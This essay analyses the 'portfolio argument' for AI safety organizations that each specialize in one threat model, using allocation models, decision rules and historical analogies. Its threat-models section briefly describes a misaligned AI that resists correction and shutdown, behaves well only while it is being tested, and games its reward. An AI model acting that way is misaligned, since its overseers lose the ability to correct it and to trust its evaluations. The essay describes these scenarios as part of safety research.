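# The Portfolio Argument for AI Safety Organizations That Each Specialize in One Threat Model

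## What the argument says and the terms it needs

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. People in the field disagree about where the worst harm would come from. Some fear that AI systems will escape human control. Others worry more about people who use AI as a weapon, or about societies that hand so much over to machines that human choices stop mattering. Many organizations work on only one of these dangers, and the portfolio argument is a defence of this specialization. The name comes from investment, where someone who cannot tell which company will do well buys shares in several. The argument is that if nobody can tell which danger matters most, organizations that each commit to a different one cover more possibilities together than any could alone.

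The portfolio argument needs a reason why each organization should stake everything on one threat model when it could cover several. This is less obvious than the claim that the field as a whole should not stake everything on one. To state the argument, we first need to define some terms carefully.

### Threat models

A threat model is an account of how AI would cause a catastrophe: which systems, by what steps, and why ordinary precautions would fail.

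In the oldest example, developers build a system far more capable than people and fail to give it exactly the goals they intended. Power and resources would help it reach almost any goal, and a shutdown would stop it, so it acts against anyone who might correct it. Testing is a weak precaution because a system that can recognize a test can behave well until the test is over. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) works on this danger. It describes human extinction as the default outcome and wants all AI development to stop until someone solves alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match human intentions.

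In misuse, by contrast, the harmful intent is human. The AI group at SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, exists to keep anyone from using AI to cause a biological catastrophe such as a pandemic. In *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, his farewell post as the group's director, Donoughe says it is plausible that people with AI tools could engineer pathogens worse than any likely to arise naturally. He points out that learning from mistakes, the usual precaution with a new technology, works only while society can absorb each mistake. The group runs tests to measure how close the danger is. In one, AI agents attempted technical steps toward assembling viral DNA, and the leading models matched or beat biologists with doctorates, who averaged 24 percent.

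*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a third danger, which requires neither a rebellious AI nor a malicious person. AI replaces human labor and thought in the economy, culture and government, one useful improvement at a time. As that happens, voting and consumer choice lose their influence over institutions. There may never be an alarming event that prompts anyone to intervene. Jan Kulveit coordinates a research group in Prague whose subjects include the interactions of AI systems with each other and with people, as well as models of AI risk in general (Center for Theoretical Study, *Natural and artificial intelligence*). The group is therefore less specialized in gradual disempowerment than SecureBio's AI group is in misuse.

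Labels like "misuse" are still too coarse to plan with. The talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models* uses bioweapons to show that the same weapon can lead to opposite policy advice, depending on who might use it. Releasing powerful AI models for anyone to download looks reckless if the worry is terrorists. But if the worry is governments, which have built most of the worst bioweapons, the attackers will have the AI anyway and open release may help the defenders.

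In *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, the researcher Rohin Shah divides a threat model into two parts. A development model describes how people come to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, which he uses loosely for any powerful AI system), and a risk model describes how AGI then leads to catastrophe. His slides show what goes wrong when either part is missing. A system that always picks the action scoring highest on some fixed measure of value would clearly be dangerous, and there are obvious remedies to try, such as making it optimize less strongly or having it learn the right measure from human behavior. But without an account of how anyone would come to build such a system, Shah cannot say how likely it is. Systems that learn from rewards or from predicting text are both plausible routes to AGI, but without an account of how they lead to catastrophe, he does not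 know what to fix.

Shah's own threat model fills in both parts. Neural networks acquire general skills by training on many kinds of task. When the world changes, as in a pandemic, the system adapts competently and still has large effects, but it no longer does what people want. Researchers could respond in fairly concrete ways, by looking inside the network to see whether it learned the right concept, searching for situations in which it goes wrong, and having it fall back on safe behavior when conditions are unfamiliar. Even so, Shah concluded that the field did not yet have compelling examples.

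### Agendas, assumptions and organizations

Writers often run threat models together with two other things.

A research agenda is a program of work, and an organization can change its agenda while keeping the same threat model. MIRI worked on mathematical foundations from 2013 to 2018 and added engineering-heavy research in 2017. It moved much of its effort into public communication in 2023 and started a technical AI governance program in 2024. In 2025, its governance team drafted an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. Throughout, its threat model was smarter-than-human AI that nobody has managed to align. One agenda can also serve several threat models. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, is one of Shah's remedies for systems that adapt badly, but someone who fears that an AI is hiding its goals would want it just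 as much.

The other is an assumption about future AI systems, for example that they will work much like present ones. This is part of a development model, not a threat model. Two groups can both expect AGI to grow out of today's language models while one fears terrorists using it and the other fears the AGI itself.

The distinction between research agendas and threat models affects how much variety a field has. Twenty organizations with different agendas are still making one bet if all the agendas address the same threat model.

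A specialist organization puts nearly all its effort into one threat model, while a generalist divides its effort among several as a hedge. SecureBio's AI group is a clear specialist. Google DeepMind is closer to a generalist. In their approach to AGI safety, Kenton, Orr and colleagues (2025) at DeepMind list misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and develop technical measures against the first two. This may not be a hedge, since a company may cover two dangers simply because it believes in both. Specializing has a drawback. Donoughe left the directorship for a job at the research institute RAND, though he still advises SecureBio, because, he writes, the AI group lacked the position and resources to coordinate preparations on its own for the wide range of ways the future might go.

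### An early statement

Victoria Krakovna's *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (2017), a short post for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, argues that different teams should work under different assumptions. Research on the safety of future AI is speculative, she wrote, because nobody knows the systems' design, algorithms or objectives. Some of the research will turn out to be useless, but working under different assumptions makes it "more likely that at least some of us will be right."

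Krakovna's most interesting application of the argument is to MIRI, whose research she called "somewhat controversial" but thought quite useful, because it relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring. Suppose ten teams all rely on an assumption that has a 60 percent chance of being true. If an eleventh team joins them, the chance that at least one team is on the right track is still 60 percent. If the eleventh team instead adopts an incompatible assumption with a 10 percent chance of being true, the total rises to 70 percent. So a team that is probably wrong can still be the most valuable addition. Krakovna limited this to reasonable assumptions, and much depends on who decides what is reasonable.

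However, her assumptions fell along four axes rather than being threat models. The main axis was how closely future AI will resemble present AI. People who expect a close resemblance run experiments on current systems, while people who do not are drawn to theory. The other three axes concerned solutions: whether to treat a problem abstractly or concretely, whether to define a concept such as harm directly or have the AI learn it from human feedback, and whether a single unified agent is easier to make safe than a system of separate parts that check one another. The assumptions she found neglected included modular systems and the less popular learning algorithms.

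A field could fill every position on these axes and still address only one threat model. The problems Krakovna used as illustrations (teaching an AI human values, avoiding harmful side effects, stopping an AI from gaming its reward) are all cases of AI doing what its makers did not intend. None involves terrorists or a slow loss of human influence. Her reasoning about coverage still applies to threat models, including the point that a bet gains value when nobody else is making it. She remarked that views often varied quite a bit within one research group, and that the Future of Humanity Institute, a research institute at Oxford, was particularly diverse. She did not argue that an organization should hold a single view.

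In a talk the same year, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2017), in *What does and doesn't AI mean for effective altruism*, came closer to the full argument. He was mainly uncertain about when transformative AI would arrive, and he distinguished four scenarios: within 10 years, in 10 to 25, in 25 to 60, or later. Different work suits each. If AI is ten years off or less, it is too late to start a doctorate in machine learning, whereas at 10 to 25 years people have time to build careers and whole academic fields. He argued that a community should weigh each scenario's probability, its leverage (how much a year of work would change the outcome if that scenario came true), and how quickly the returns to further work diminish. He rejected working only on the most likely scenario. He also rejected doing only what seems vaguely good in every scenario, since that misses the best opportunities. He suggested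 similar thinking for the choice between working on catastrophic accidents and working on deliberate abuse. He thought most projects should have one main scenario in mind, because that forces them to be concrete.

### Five premises

Put together and applied to organizations, the argument has five premises:

1. Nobody will know in time which threat model is right.
2. Effort on any one threat model has diminishing returns: each further unit adds less than the one before.
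3. An organization achieves more by concentrating on one threat model than by dividing its effort among several.
4. Organizations will in fact choose different threat models.
5. Organizations give up their commitments when the evidence turns against them.

If the first premise is false, the field has no need to hedge. People would settle early on which danger matters, and every organization should work on it, perhaps with different research agendas. The premise describes deep uncertainty, in which informed people cannot agree on the probabilities. AI researchers cannot agree on the odds of an existential catastrophe from AI the way card players can agree on the odds of the next card. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares the estimates of language models with those of 1,321 AI researchers, and the middle 90 percent of the researchers'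 answers ran from 0 to 70 percent.

That disagreement is about the size of the danger, while the premise is about which danger it is. Better evidence on the premise comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, in which Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over three rounds and let them see one another's reasons between rounds. No single risk clearly ranked first. Dangerous AI capabilities and competition between developers tied for the highest severity, at 3.49 out of 5. The panel put the chance of catastrophe within five years at 21.5 percent from dangerous capabilities and 16.6 percent from competition, with overlapping margins of error. It gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophe if current practices continue, though a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses counted as a catastrophe, which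 is far short of extinction. These figures support covering several threats, but they fit the premise awkwardly, because several dangers may be real at once, and then "which threat model is right" is partly the wrong question.

However, DeepMind's AGI safety team reviewed the published threat models for misaligned AI and found that many contained similar arguments, so researchers may agree more than their disputes suggest. That would reduce the uncertainty among misalignment threat models, but not the uncertainty about how misalignment compares with misuse.

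The second premise, which is easier to overlook, is that additional work on the same threat model has diminishing returns. If the hundredth researcher on a problem achieved as much as the first, every researcher should join whichever threat model has the highest product of probability and leverage, however unsure everyone is, and the field would no longer be varied. Krakovna relied on diminishing returns without mentioning them. If the goal is that at least somebody is right, the first team to work on an assumption contributes everything and the next team contributes nothing.

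So uncertainty and diminishing returns together support a varied field, but they don't determine whether each organization should specialize. For example, ten organizations of thirty people could cover ten threat models in two ways. Each organization could assign three people to every threat model, or each could specialize in a different one. Either way, thirty people work on each threat model, so the field is equally varied.

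Only the third premise, that concentration makes an organization more productive, can give specialists an advantage over generalists. Without it, generalists may even be preferable, since they can reassign staff when opinions change. The added productivity must also benefit the field, not just the organization. Two specialists could campaign effectively and still offset each other's work, if one opposes open AI models because it worries about terrorists and the other supports them because it worries about governments. Cotton-Barratt had a similar worry about timing. A group that expects AI in five years might raise a public alarm, and if AI then takes twenty-five, people will have stopped listening by the time it matters.

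Dropping the fourth premise does the most damage. If all ten organizations specialize in the same threat model, three hundred people work on one danger and nobody works on the other nine. Ten generalist organizations would do much better. Advice to specialize is therefore dangerous without some reason to expect organizations to choose different threat models. Cotton-Barratt hoped that people would look at where the community departs from the ideal mix and correct for it, which requires them to know roughly what everyone else is doing and to care about it when they choose.

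The fifth premise is that organizations will drop threat models that the evidence has discredited. Otherwise, variety that was useful at first becomes wasteful. Organizations can change their minds about large matters. MIRI's founders set it up in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, and within about three years it had turned most of its research to the dangers. But the fifth premise is compatible with the first, that nobody will know in time which threat model is right, only if evidence can count against one threat model without establishing another. For example, if careful trials kept finding that AI gave amateurs no useful help with pathogens, the case for working on that kind of misuse would weaken, but nobody would know any more about unintended goals or a gradual loss of human influence.

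## Why a field should spread its effort over several threat models

When work on each threat model has diminishing returns, a field should usually spread its effort over several of them, even if everyone in the field agrees on how likely each one is. A small numerical example shows why, and how far to spread the effort.

### Thirty people and three rivals

Suppose a field has thirty people to assign among three threat models, A, B and C, exactly one of which is correct. The field gives A a probability of 0.6, B 0.3 and C 0.1. If n people work on the correct threat model, they prevent the catastrophe with probability 1 − e^(−n/10). People who work on an incorrect one achieve nothing. The probability of prevention is 0.63 with ten people on the correct model, 0.86 with twenty and 0.95 with thirty, so the first ten help far more than the last ten.

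The numbers are hypothetical, since nobody has measured how the chance of averting an AI catastrophe depends on headcount. *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* (Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues, 2016) provides some evidence that research grants have diminishing returns, though giving a researcher more money is not the same as putting another researcher on a problem.

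If everyone in the field is working on A, the most likely threat model, several of them should move to B. With everyone on A, the field succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.95, or 0.570, but A's team is so large that its thirtieth member adds only 0.3 percentage points to that probability. The same person would add 2.9 points on B, where nobody is working.

Moving people between threat models stops helping when one more person would add the same amount on every threat model that has a team. That amount is the credence in the threat model multiplied by the marginal return, which is how much that person would raise the chance of success if the threat model is correct. A threat model should get nobody if even its first worker would add less than this.

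In this example, the marginal return with n people already at work is e^(−n/10) divided by 10. Write a, b and c for the three team sizes. The division by 10 cancels, and the rule becomes

0.6e^(−a/10) = 0.3e^(−b/10) = 0.1e^(−c/10), where a + b + c = 30.

Comparing A with B gives e^((a−b)/10) = 2, so A should have 10 ln 2, or about 6.9, more people than B. Likewise, A should have 10 ln 6, or about 17.9, more people than C. With thirty people in total, the best split is about 18.3 on A, 11.4 on B and 0.4 on C, and the field succeeds with probability 0.711. An even split of ten each gives 0.632. This is better than putting everyone on A, but it puts too many people on C, which is only one sixth as likely as A.

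If the field grows one person at a time, the first seven people should all join A. New people should then divide equally between A and B until the field has about 29 people. After that, each threat model should get a third of the newcomers, even though the credences still differ. A field of three hundred would have about 108 people on A, 101 on B and 90 on C. The exact shares depend on the formula, but a small field should generally cover fewer threat models than a large one, so advice to concentrate could be right when a field has five people and wrong once it has fifty.

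The example also doesn't support the idea that every threat model deserves an organization. C is barely worth covering with thirty people. If the field ignored C and divided its people optimally between A and B, its chance of success would fall by only about 0.0001.

### When people dispute the credences

The calculations so far assume that the field knows its credences, but under deep uncertainty it doesn't. Suppose the field assigns its people and then finds that it had swapped the credences of A and B, so that B deserved 0.6 and A only 0.3. If it used the best split, its probability of success is still 0.663, but if it put everyone on A, that probability falls from 0.570 to 0.285. The table also includes two other splits, and its last column covers the case in which C turns out to be correct.

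| People on A, B and C | Original credences | A and B swapped | C is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 0, 0 | 0.570 | 0.285 | 0 |
| 18.3, 11.4, 0.4 | 0.711 | 0.663 | 0.036 |
| 15, 15, 0 | 0.699 | 0.699 | 0 |
| 10, 10, 10 | 0.632 | 0.632 | 0.632 |

The field could choose among these splits by expected value, weighting each possible result by its probability and selecting the split with the highest total. To do this, it must settle on some credences. If it considers the original and swapped figures equally trustworthy, it can average them to get 0.45 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.1 for C. The best split is then fifteen people on A, fifteen on B and nobody on C.

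Minimax regret is a way to choose a split without settling on credences. A split's regret is the difference between its result and the best result achievable by someone who knew the truth. The method is to choose the split whose largest possible regret is smallest. If the only dispute is whether to swap A and B, the best achievable success is 0.711 either way. Putting everyone on A could produce a regret of 0.426. The largest regret is 0.079 for the even split, 0.048 for the original best split and 0.012 for fifteen and fifteen. So here the two methods lead to the same choice.

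In *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, the economist Manski (2009) imagines that a fatal disease called x-pox has infected an entire community. Doctors know that one of two treatments works, but not which one, and taking both is fatal. If the health agency gives everyone the same treatment, either everyone lives or everyone dies, but if it gives each treatment to half the community, exactly half will live.

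Dividing the treatments doesn't increase the expected number of survivors. If they are equally likely to work, half the community survives on average under either plan, and if one is even slightly more likely to work, giving it to everyone saves more people on average. This is because returns don't diminish when the thousandth patient benefits as much as the first. Minimax regret does favor the half-and-half plan, since the whole community would die if everyone got the wrong treatment, while at most half would die if the treatments were divided. A research field with diminishing returns therefore has a reason to spread its effort that the health agency lacks. Minimax regret is an additional reason for people who distrust their credences.

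However, diversifying lets the agency guarantee that half the community will live, while an AI safety field that spreads its effort improves the odds for everyone but may still lose everything. Manski acknowledges a related limit in climate policy, where governments can try different emissions rules on different firms but everyone shares the resulting climate.

Minimax regret differs from maximin, the rule a pessimist might use, which selects the option with the best worst case. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, explains that the two rules agree in special cases, particularly when the best achievable result is the same whatever the truth turns out to be. That condition holds in the dispute over A and B.

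In one of his earlier examples, a school district knows that students complete an average of 2.7 grades of high school under its present curriculum, while a new program could produce any average from 0 to 4. Under maximin, the district would never try the new program, because its worst case is 0. Under minimax regret, the district would assign it (4 − 2.7)/(4 − 0), or 32.5 percent, of the students. If the field followed the same approach, it would assign some people to a new threat model without waiting for proof that it beats the established ones.

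If the field has no credences and knows only that A, B or C is correct, the minimax-regret split is ten people on each. This guarantees a 0.632 chance of success whichever is correct, whereas the split that maximized expected value has almost no chance if the answer is C. *Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity*, a forum post about a finance result by Georg Pflug, Alois Pichler and David Wozabal, draws a similar lesson for donors, that equal shares come close to maximizing the minimum expected value when all the options are highly and about equally uncertain.

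Equal shares, however, depend on who writes the list. If somebody adds seven far-fetched threat models to the original three, each of the ten gets three people, and the guaranteed chance of success falls from 0.632 to 0.259. So a field needs some credences, at least to judge which threat models are plausible enough to include. It can reasonably go further by agreeing on rough ranges for those credences and applying minimax regret within them.

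### When a field should concentrate

Spreading effort is wrong if one threat model is far more likely than the rest. In the example, putting all thirty people on A is best only when A is at least e³ (about 20) times as likely as its nearest rival. Credences of 0.96 and 0.04 would qualify, but 0.9 and 0.1 would not. The necessary ratio is smaller for a smaller field, and with ten people it is e (about 2.7).

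Concentration can also be right when a team achieves little until it reaches a minimum size. A laboratory may need costly equipment, or a policy group may need lawyers and engineers as well as researchers. Marginal returns then rise before they diminish, and the equal-marginal-return rule can mislead because it compares only small moves. One person who leaves A to start a team on B may achieve nothing, even if ten people moving together would achieve a lot.

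If the first ten people on each threat model achieve nothing and the formula applies only to the people after them, an even split of the thirty achieves nothing. The best division between A and B succeeds with probability 0.385, while putting everyone on A succeeds with probability 0.519. If only the first five achieve nothing, dividing the field between A and B is again better, at 0.588 against 0.551 for putting everyone on A.

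Field size matters here too. Suppose the minimum is still ten but the field has sixty people. The best division between A and B now succeeds with probability 0.785, compared with 0.596 for everyone on A. A minimum team size is therefore a strong reason to concentrate in a young field and a weak one in a large field. (Upkeep costs, the staff time an organization spends on staying expert in each threat model it covers, are a different matter, since they bear on how organizations divide the work.)

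### What parallel research can achieve

Economists studied a similar problem during the Cold War, when the US Air Force had to decide how many competing aircraft designs to develop at once. Richard Nelson's *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), written at the RAND Corporation, recommended parallel projects when the technical advance is large, the best design is very uncertain, and prototypes are cheap compared with the complete system. Nelson developed the argument in a 1961 article, and Scherer's *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (2011) explains and criticizes that article's main example.

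In the example, the Air Force wants one new fighter. A prototype costs $10 million and takes twenty months. It has a 40 percent chance of being a good design, which would take another $50 million and twenty months to finish. Otherwise, finishing it would take $100 million and fifty months. With one prototype, the fighter costs $90 million and takes 58 months on average. With two, the Air Force pays for an extra prototype but is more likely to have a good design to finish, so the averages fall to $88 million and 50.8 months. Prototypes beyond two save more time but raise the average cost. If each month of delay costs $1 million, three prototypes are best.

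Scherer objects that Nelson overlooked the cheaper plan of trying prototypes one at a time and stopping at the first good design. With at most three attempts, this costs $80.4 million on average but takes 65.7 months. Once delay costs $1 million a month, Nelson's three simultaneous prototypes are cheaper overall, at about $137 million against $146 million. The case for working in parallel therefore depends largely on urgency. Scherer adds that testing in sequence is more attractive when each failure provides useful information for the next attempt. In his calculations, testing in two rounds was substantially more profitable than testing everything at once, but a third or fourth round added little.

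The portfolio argument rests on the assumption that the field cannot count on having forty years to prepare for advanced AI. With that much time, it could investigate one threat model at a time.

A more serious difference is that Nelson's designs are competing solutions to a problem everyone agrees on, which makes them more like research agendas than threat models. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* also makes its argument conditional on early work being able to reduce the uncertainty substantially. Test flights do this by showing which design is better before the Air Force pays for full development, but early work on a threat model may not. Nelson's reasoning therefore supports cheap exploration of many threat models more strongly than it supports a large permanent organization for each.

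The effort to build the atomic bomb is a famous case of parallel research. The bomb needed either uranium-235 or plutonium, and nobody knew how to produce enough of either. According to the US Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010), scientists were considering four processes in May 1942. Gaseous diffusion, centrifuges and electromagnetic separation would extract uranium-235 from ordinary uranium, while a nuclear reactor would make plutonium. (Scherer counts five approaches, each expected to cost about $100 million.) The scientific leaders could not tell which process was best, so they recommended developing all four as fast as possible.

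Relying on any one of the favored methods would have been risky. Many scientists at first favored the centrifuge, but vibration kept causing parts of the test model to fail, and the project canceled it that November. British scientists had recommended gaseous diffusion and dismissed the alternatives. Diffusion required a barrier with millions of tiny holes per square inch, which for a long time nobody could make well enough, and by July 1944 even the British had given up on it. The project's scientific committee had briefly considered relying entirely on electromagnetic separation, but when the electromagnetic plant started up in late 1943, its magnets shorted out and its tanks leaked.

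The project survived these failures partly by combining processes. It redesigned the electromagnetic plant to take partly enriched uranium from the diffusion plant. It also used liquid thermal diffusion, which a government committee had dismissed in 1940. The Navy had kept working on this process even though President Roosevelt had excluded the Navy from the bomb effort. In 1944, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, ordered a large thermal diffusion plant to supply the electromagnetic one.

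By the end of 1945, the government had spent $512 million on the gaseous diffusion plant, $478 million on the electromagnetic plant, $390 million on the plutonium works at Hanford and $16 million on the thermal diffusion plant, according to the Brookings Institution's *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. These four made up about 74 percent of the project's $1.89 billion cost. Gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation together produced the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, as Scherer notes, and the Nagasaki bomb used plutonium. The centrifuge delivered nothing during the war, though it later became the preferred method of poorer countries.

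The Manhattan Project is only one case, famous because it succeeded, and Scherer knew of no systematic evidence on how often organizations develop approaches in parallel. The project also had plenty of money and an agreed goal. Its managers could measure how much uranium-235 a plant had produced, while an AI safety organization has no comparable way to measure whether its threat model is correct. The case does show that experts can misjudge which approach will work, even when they understand the problem well. According to Scherer, the ranking of the methods by perceived promise changed several times between 1940 and 1943.

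### Dangers that are all real

The three threat models in the first example were rivals, so two of the three teams were bound to be working on the wrong problem. But AI could help terrorists build a pathogen in the same decade that another AI system escapes human control. Dangers like these are joint threats, meaning they can all be real at once, and a field has to deal with each of them.

Suppose there are two independent dangers. If nobody works on them, the larger will cause a catastrophe with probability 0.6 and the smaller with probability 0.3. Humanity survives only if it avoids both, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.7, or 0.28. If n people work on a danger, they multiply its probability by e^(−n/10). With a people on the larger danger and b on the smaller, the chance of survival is

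(1 − 0.6e^(−a/10)) × (1 − 0.3e^(−b/10)).

If all twenty people in the field work on the larger danger, they reduce its probability from 0.6 to about 0.08, but the smaller danger remains at 0.3, and the chance of survival is 0.643. The best split is about 13.5 people on the larger danger and 6.5 on the smaller. This brings the probability of each danger to about 0.156 and raises the chance of survival to 0.712.

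If nobody works on the smaller danger, humanity still faces a 30 percent chance of catastrophe even if the field eliminates the larger one completely, so its chance of survival cannot exceed 0.7. A million people working only on the larger danger would therefore do worse than twenty working on both. The 0.7 limit holds whether or not the dangers are independent, as long as the neglected danger has a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and the other work does nothing to reduce it.

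The best split in this example would be the same if the two threat models were rivals with credences of 0.6 and 0.3. In both cases, A's team (or the team on the larger danger) should have 10 ln 2 more people than the other team. So a funder who isn't sure whether two threat models are rivals or joint threats may not need to find out before assigning people.

Whether threat models are rivals or joint threats does affect how to judge the organizations afterwards. If only one model can be correct and it turns out to be A, the people who worked on B contributed nothing, although starting their team may have been a good bet. If several threats can be real at once, confirming one does not refute the others. For example, proof that AI can help terrorists build a pathogen would not show that the people worried about losing control of AI were mistaken.

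Organizations that work on joint threats also make each other's work more valuable. Reducing the larger danger does more good when the smaller one is less likely to kill everyone. When the field reduces the smaller danger from 0.3 to 0.156, each person working on the larger danger contributes about 21 percent more to humanity's chance of survival. Under the rival structure, the work of A's team is equally valuable whether or not anyone works on B.

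### Which structure fits AI threat models

Most of the broad categories of AI danger can occur together. Preventing misuse, for example, does not automatically prevent loss of control or gradual disempowerment. The panel of Saeri and colleagues rated 18 risks at least 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe. If those risks were independent and each had exactly a 10 percent chance, the chance of avoiding all 18 would be only 15 percent. They clearly aren't independent, since competition between developers, for example, may lead companies to release dangerous capabilities too early. The 15 percent is therefore not a forecast, but it shows how quickly modest risks can add up.

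Some of the narrower disagreements are between views that cannot both be true. Advanced AI cannot first arrive both within ten years and after 25, so at most one of Cotton-Barratt's timing scenarios is correct. Accounts of misalignment are harder to classify. MIRI's and Shah's could be competing accounts of how the first dangerous system will fail, or each could be right about a different system. DeepMind also found overlap among misalignment threat models, which suggests that some of them are not separate alternatives.

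The field probably faces a mixture, with several joint dangers and rival accounts of how some of them would happen. Suppose the larger danger in the previous example is misalignment, with two equally likely rival accounts, and work on the wrong account achieves nothing. The smaller danger is misuse, and everyone agrees on how it would happen. The field then does best by assigning about 7.2 of its twenty people to each account of misalignment and 5.6 to misuse, which gives a 0.587 chance of survival. If it covered only one account of misalignment, the highest chance it could achieve would be 0.528. If it learned which account was correct before assigning anyone, the chance would be 0.712, so research that settled this dispute early could be worth more than another team.

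## Why organizations might specialize instead of each covering several threat models

If an organization gains nothing by concentrating on one threat model, the field does about equally well with specialists or generalists. In the example with three rival threat models, the credences are 0.6 in A, 0.3 in B and 0.1 in C. The thirty people in that example could form three organizations of ten. If two organizations specialize in A and one in B, the field succeeds with probability 0.708. If all three are generalists, and each assigns about 6.1 people to A, 3.8 to B and 0.1 to C, the probability is 0.711. The generalists do slightly better because they can match the best split exactly, which specialists can't do in blocks of ten.

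### What an upkeep cost changes

Suppose now that each threat model an organization covers has an upkeep cost of two people, who read new research, keep up contacts and train newcomers but do nothing that directly reduces the danger. A specialist then has eight productive people. With two specialists on A and one on B, sixteen people work productively on A and eight on B, and the field succeeds with probability

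0.6 × (1 − e^(−1.6)) + 0.3 × (1 − e^(−0.8)) = 0.644.

A generalist that covers both A and B must spend staff time on upkeep for each, which leaves it six productive people. Three such generalists have eighteen in total. Their best split is about 12.5 on A and 5.5 on B, which gives the field a 0.555 probability of success. If they also covered C, the extra upkeep would lower that probability to 0.434.

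The specialists would still do better if upkeep took much less time. The two groups do equally well when upkeep takes about 0.08 of a person per threat model, or roughly three hours a week. The specialists also do better if A and B are independent joint threats with probabilities 0.6 and 0.3 of causing a catastrophe. Humanity then survives with probability 0.760 under the specialists and 0.685 under the generalists.

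The table adds two other ways to organize the thirty people.

| Arrangement | No upkeep cost | Upkeep of two people per threat model |
|---|---|---|
| Three specialists, two on A and one on B | 0.708 | 0.644 |
| Three generalists covering A and B | 0.711 | 0.555 |
| Three specialists, all on A | 0.570 | 0.546 |
| One organization of thirty covering A and B | 0.711 | 0.669 |

Three specialists who all choose A do slightly worse than the generalists, even counting the upkeep cost, so specializing helps the field only if organizations choose different threat models.

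The last row is a harder case for the portfolio argument. A single large generalist beats the three small specialists because it maintains expertise in A once, while the two specialists in A each maintain their own. Two specialists of about 18.5 and 11.5 people would also reach 0.669. Duplicating expertise hurts the field, but a large organization with a department for each threat model avoids this as well as separate organizations do. The upkeep of expertise is therefore a reason for small organizations to specialize, but not a reason for the field to consist of small organizations.

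### Where the costs come from

The figure of two people is invented, but different threat models do call for different expertise. Testing whether AI can help assemble a virus takes knowledge of laboratory biology, and little of that carries over to studying how governments might stop depending on their citizens, which takes political science and economics. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar reason for leaving structural risks out of Google DeepMind's technical program. These harms arise from interactions among many people, organizations or AI systems, with no single one at fault, and each often needs its own approach.

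Hiring makes it harder to cover several threat models. An organization without a biologist will struggle to tell a good biologist from a bad one, and a good one may not want to be the only biologist on staff. A ten-person organization has room for a strong group in one subject or isolated experts in several.

Staff who share premises can also skip some arguments. Even within the AI company Anthropic, two people who work on alignment have written quite different assessments of how it is going. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post from late 2025, one of them considers most current language models fairly well aligned but remains very worried, because the field has barely encountered the parts of the problem that might be hard. In *Alignment is not solved*, the other is more optimistic than ever, arguing that people only have to build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment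 research and trustworthy enough to continue it, rather than align a superintelligence themselves.

The post expressing worry began as an internal document, and its writer thanks nineteen people for discussion and comments, which took a lot of expert time. An organization whose staff all accept one view can spend that time on research, although it will probably be slower to notice if the view is wrong. The debate counts as useful work rather than upkeep only if it changes what somebody does.

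A specialist also has a clearer standard for choosing projects. A group working to prevent engineered pandemics can judge any proposal by how much it would reduce the chance of one. A generalist must compare that proposal with one for making AI systems more honest, without a common unit for measuring both. Its leaders might then choose projects that sound vaguely useful for everything, a habit Cotton-Barratt warned against.

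A large organization can set up departments to make expertise easier to maintain and staff easier to hire, but this helps less when threat models call for different premises and standards. The departments still compete for one budget, and the organization usually takes a single public position on questions such as whether AI development should continue. A misalignment team inside an AI company could hardly campaign in its employer's name for a halt to all AI development, as MIRI can. Such conflicts are a better reason for separate organizations than the work of maintaining expertise, and this reason applies to organizations of any size.

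### Levins's fitness sets

Ecologists face the same question about animals and plants. In an unpredictable environment, a species might evolve one type that copes with all conditions or a mixture of types that each do well in different conditions. The ecologist Richard Levins introduced a graphical method for comparing these possibilities in 1962. *Phenotypic diversity as an adaptation to environmental uncertainty* (Donaldson-Matasci, Lachmann and Bergstrom, 2008) explains and extends his method.

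Each type of organism the species could produce is a point on a graph with success in dry years on one axis and success in wet years on the other. Together, these points make up the fitness set. If a population mixes two types, its success in each kind of year is the weighted average of theirs, so it lies on the straight line between their two points.

When the trade-off between dry and wet years is mild, a type in between does nearly as well in each kind of year as the specialist for that kind. Its point lies beyond the line, so no mixture of specialists can beat it. When the trade-off is steep, the type in between does badly in both kinds of year and its point falls short of the line, so a mixture of specialists can achieve results that no single type can.

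Donaldson-Matasci and her co-authors illustrate this with frogs that lay their eggs in temporary ponds. A tadpole that takes longer to turn into a frog is larger and fitter, but it dies if the pond dries up first. In their model, the trade-off is steep between 34 and 48 days. If the best single time lies in that range, the frogs do better by producing some tadpoles that take 34 days and others that take 48. Between 32 and 34 days the trade-off is mild, and mixing doesn't help.

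The upkeep cost also creates a steep trade-off. If one organization specializes in A and another in B, each has eight productive people, for an average of four per organization on each threat model. A generalist that divides its people equally has only three on each. Without the upkeep cost, both figures would be five, which is why the two arrangements came out almost even. In general, specialists achieve more in total when a generalist would achieve less than half as much on each of two threat models as a specialist would on one.

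A steep trade-off isn't enough, because mixing types raises a population's growth rate only if the uncertainty affects every animal at once, as a drought does. If each animal's luck is independent, good and bad luck average out within each generation, and a population made up of the best single type grows just as fast. AI safety organizations face shared uncertainty, like animals in a drought, because if a threat model is wrong, it is wrong for everyone who works on it.

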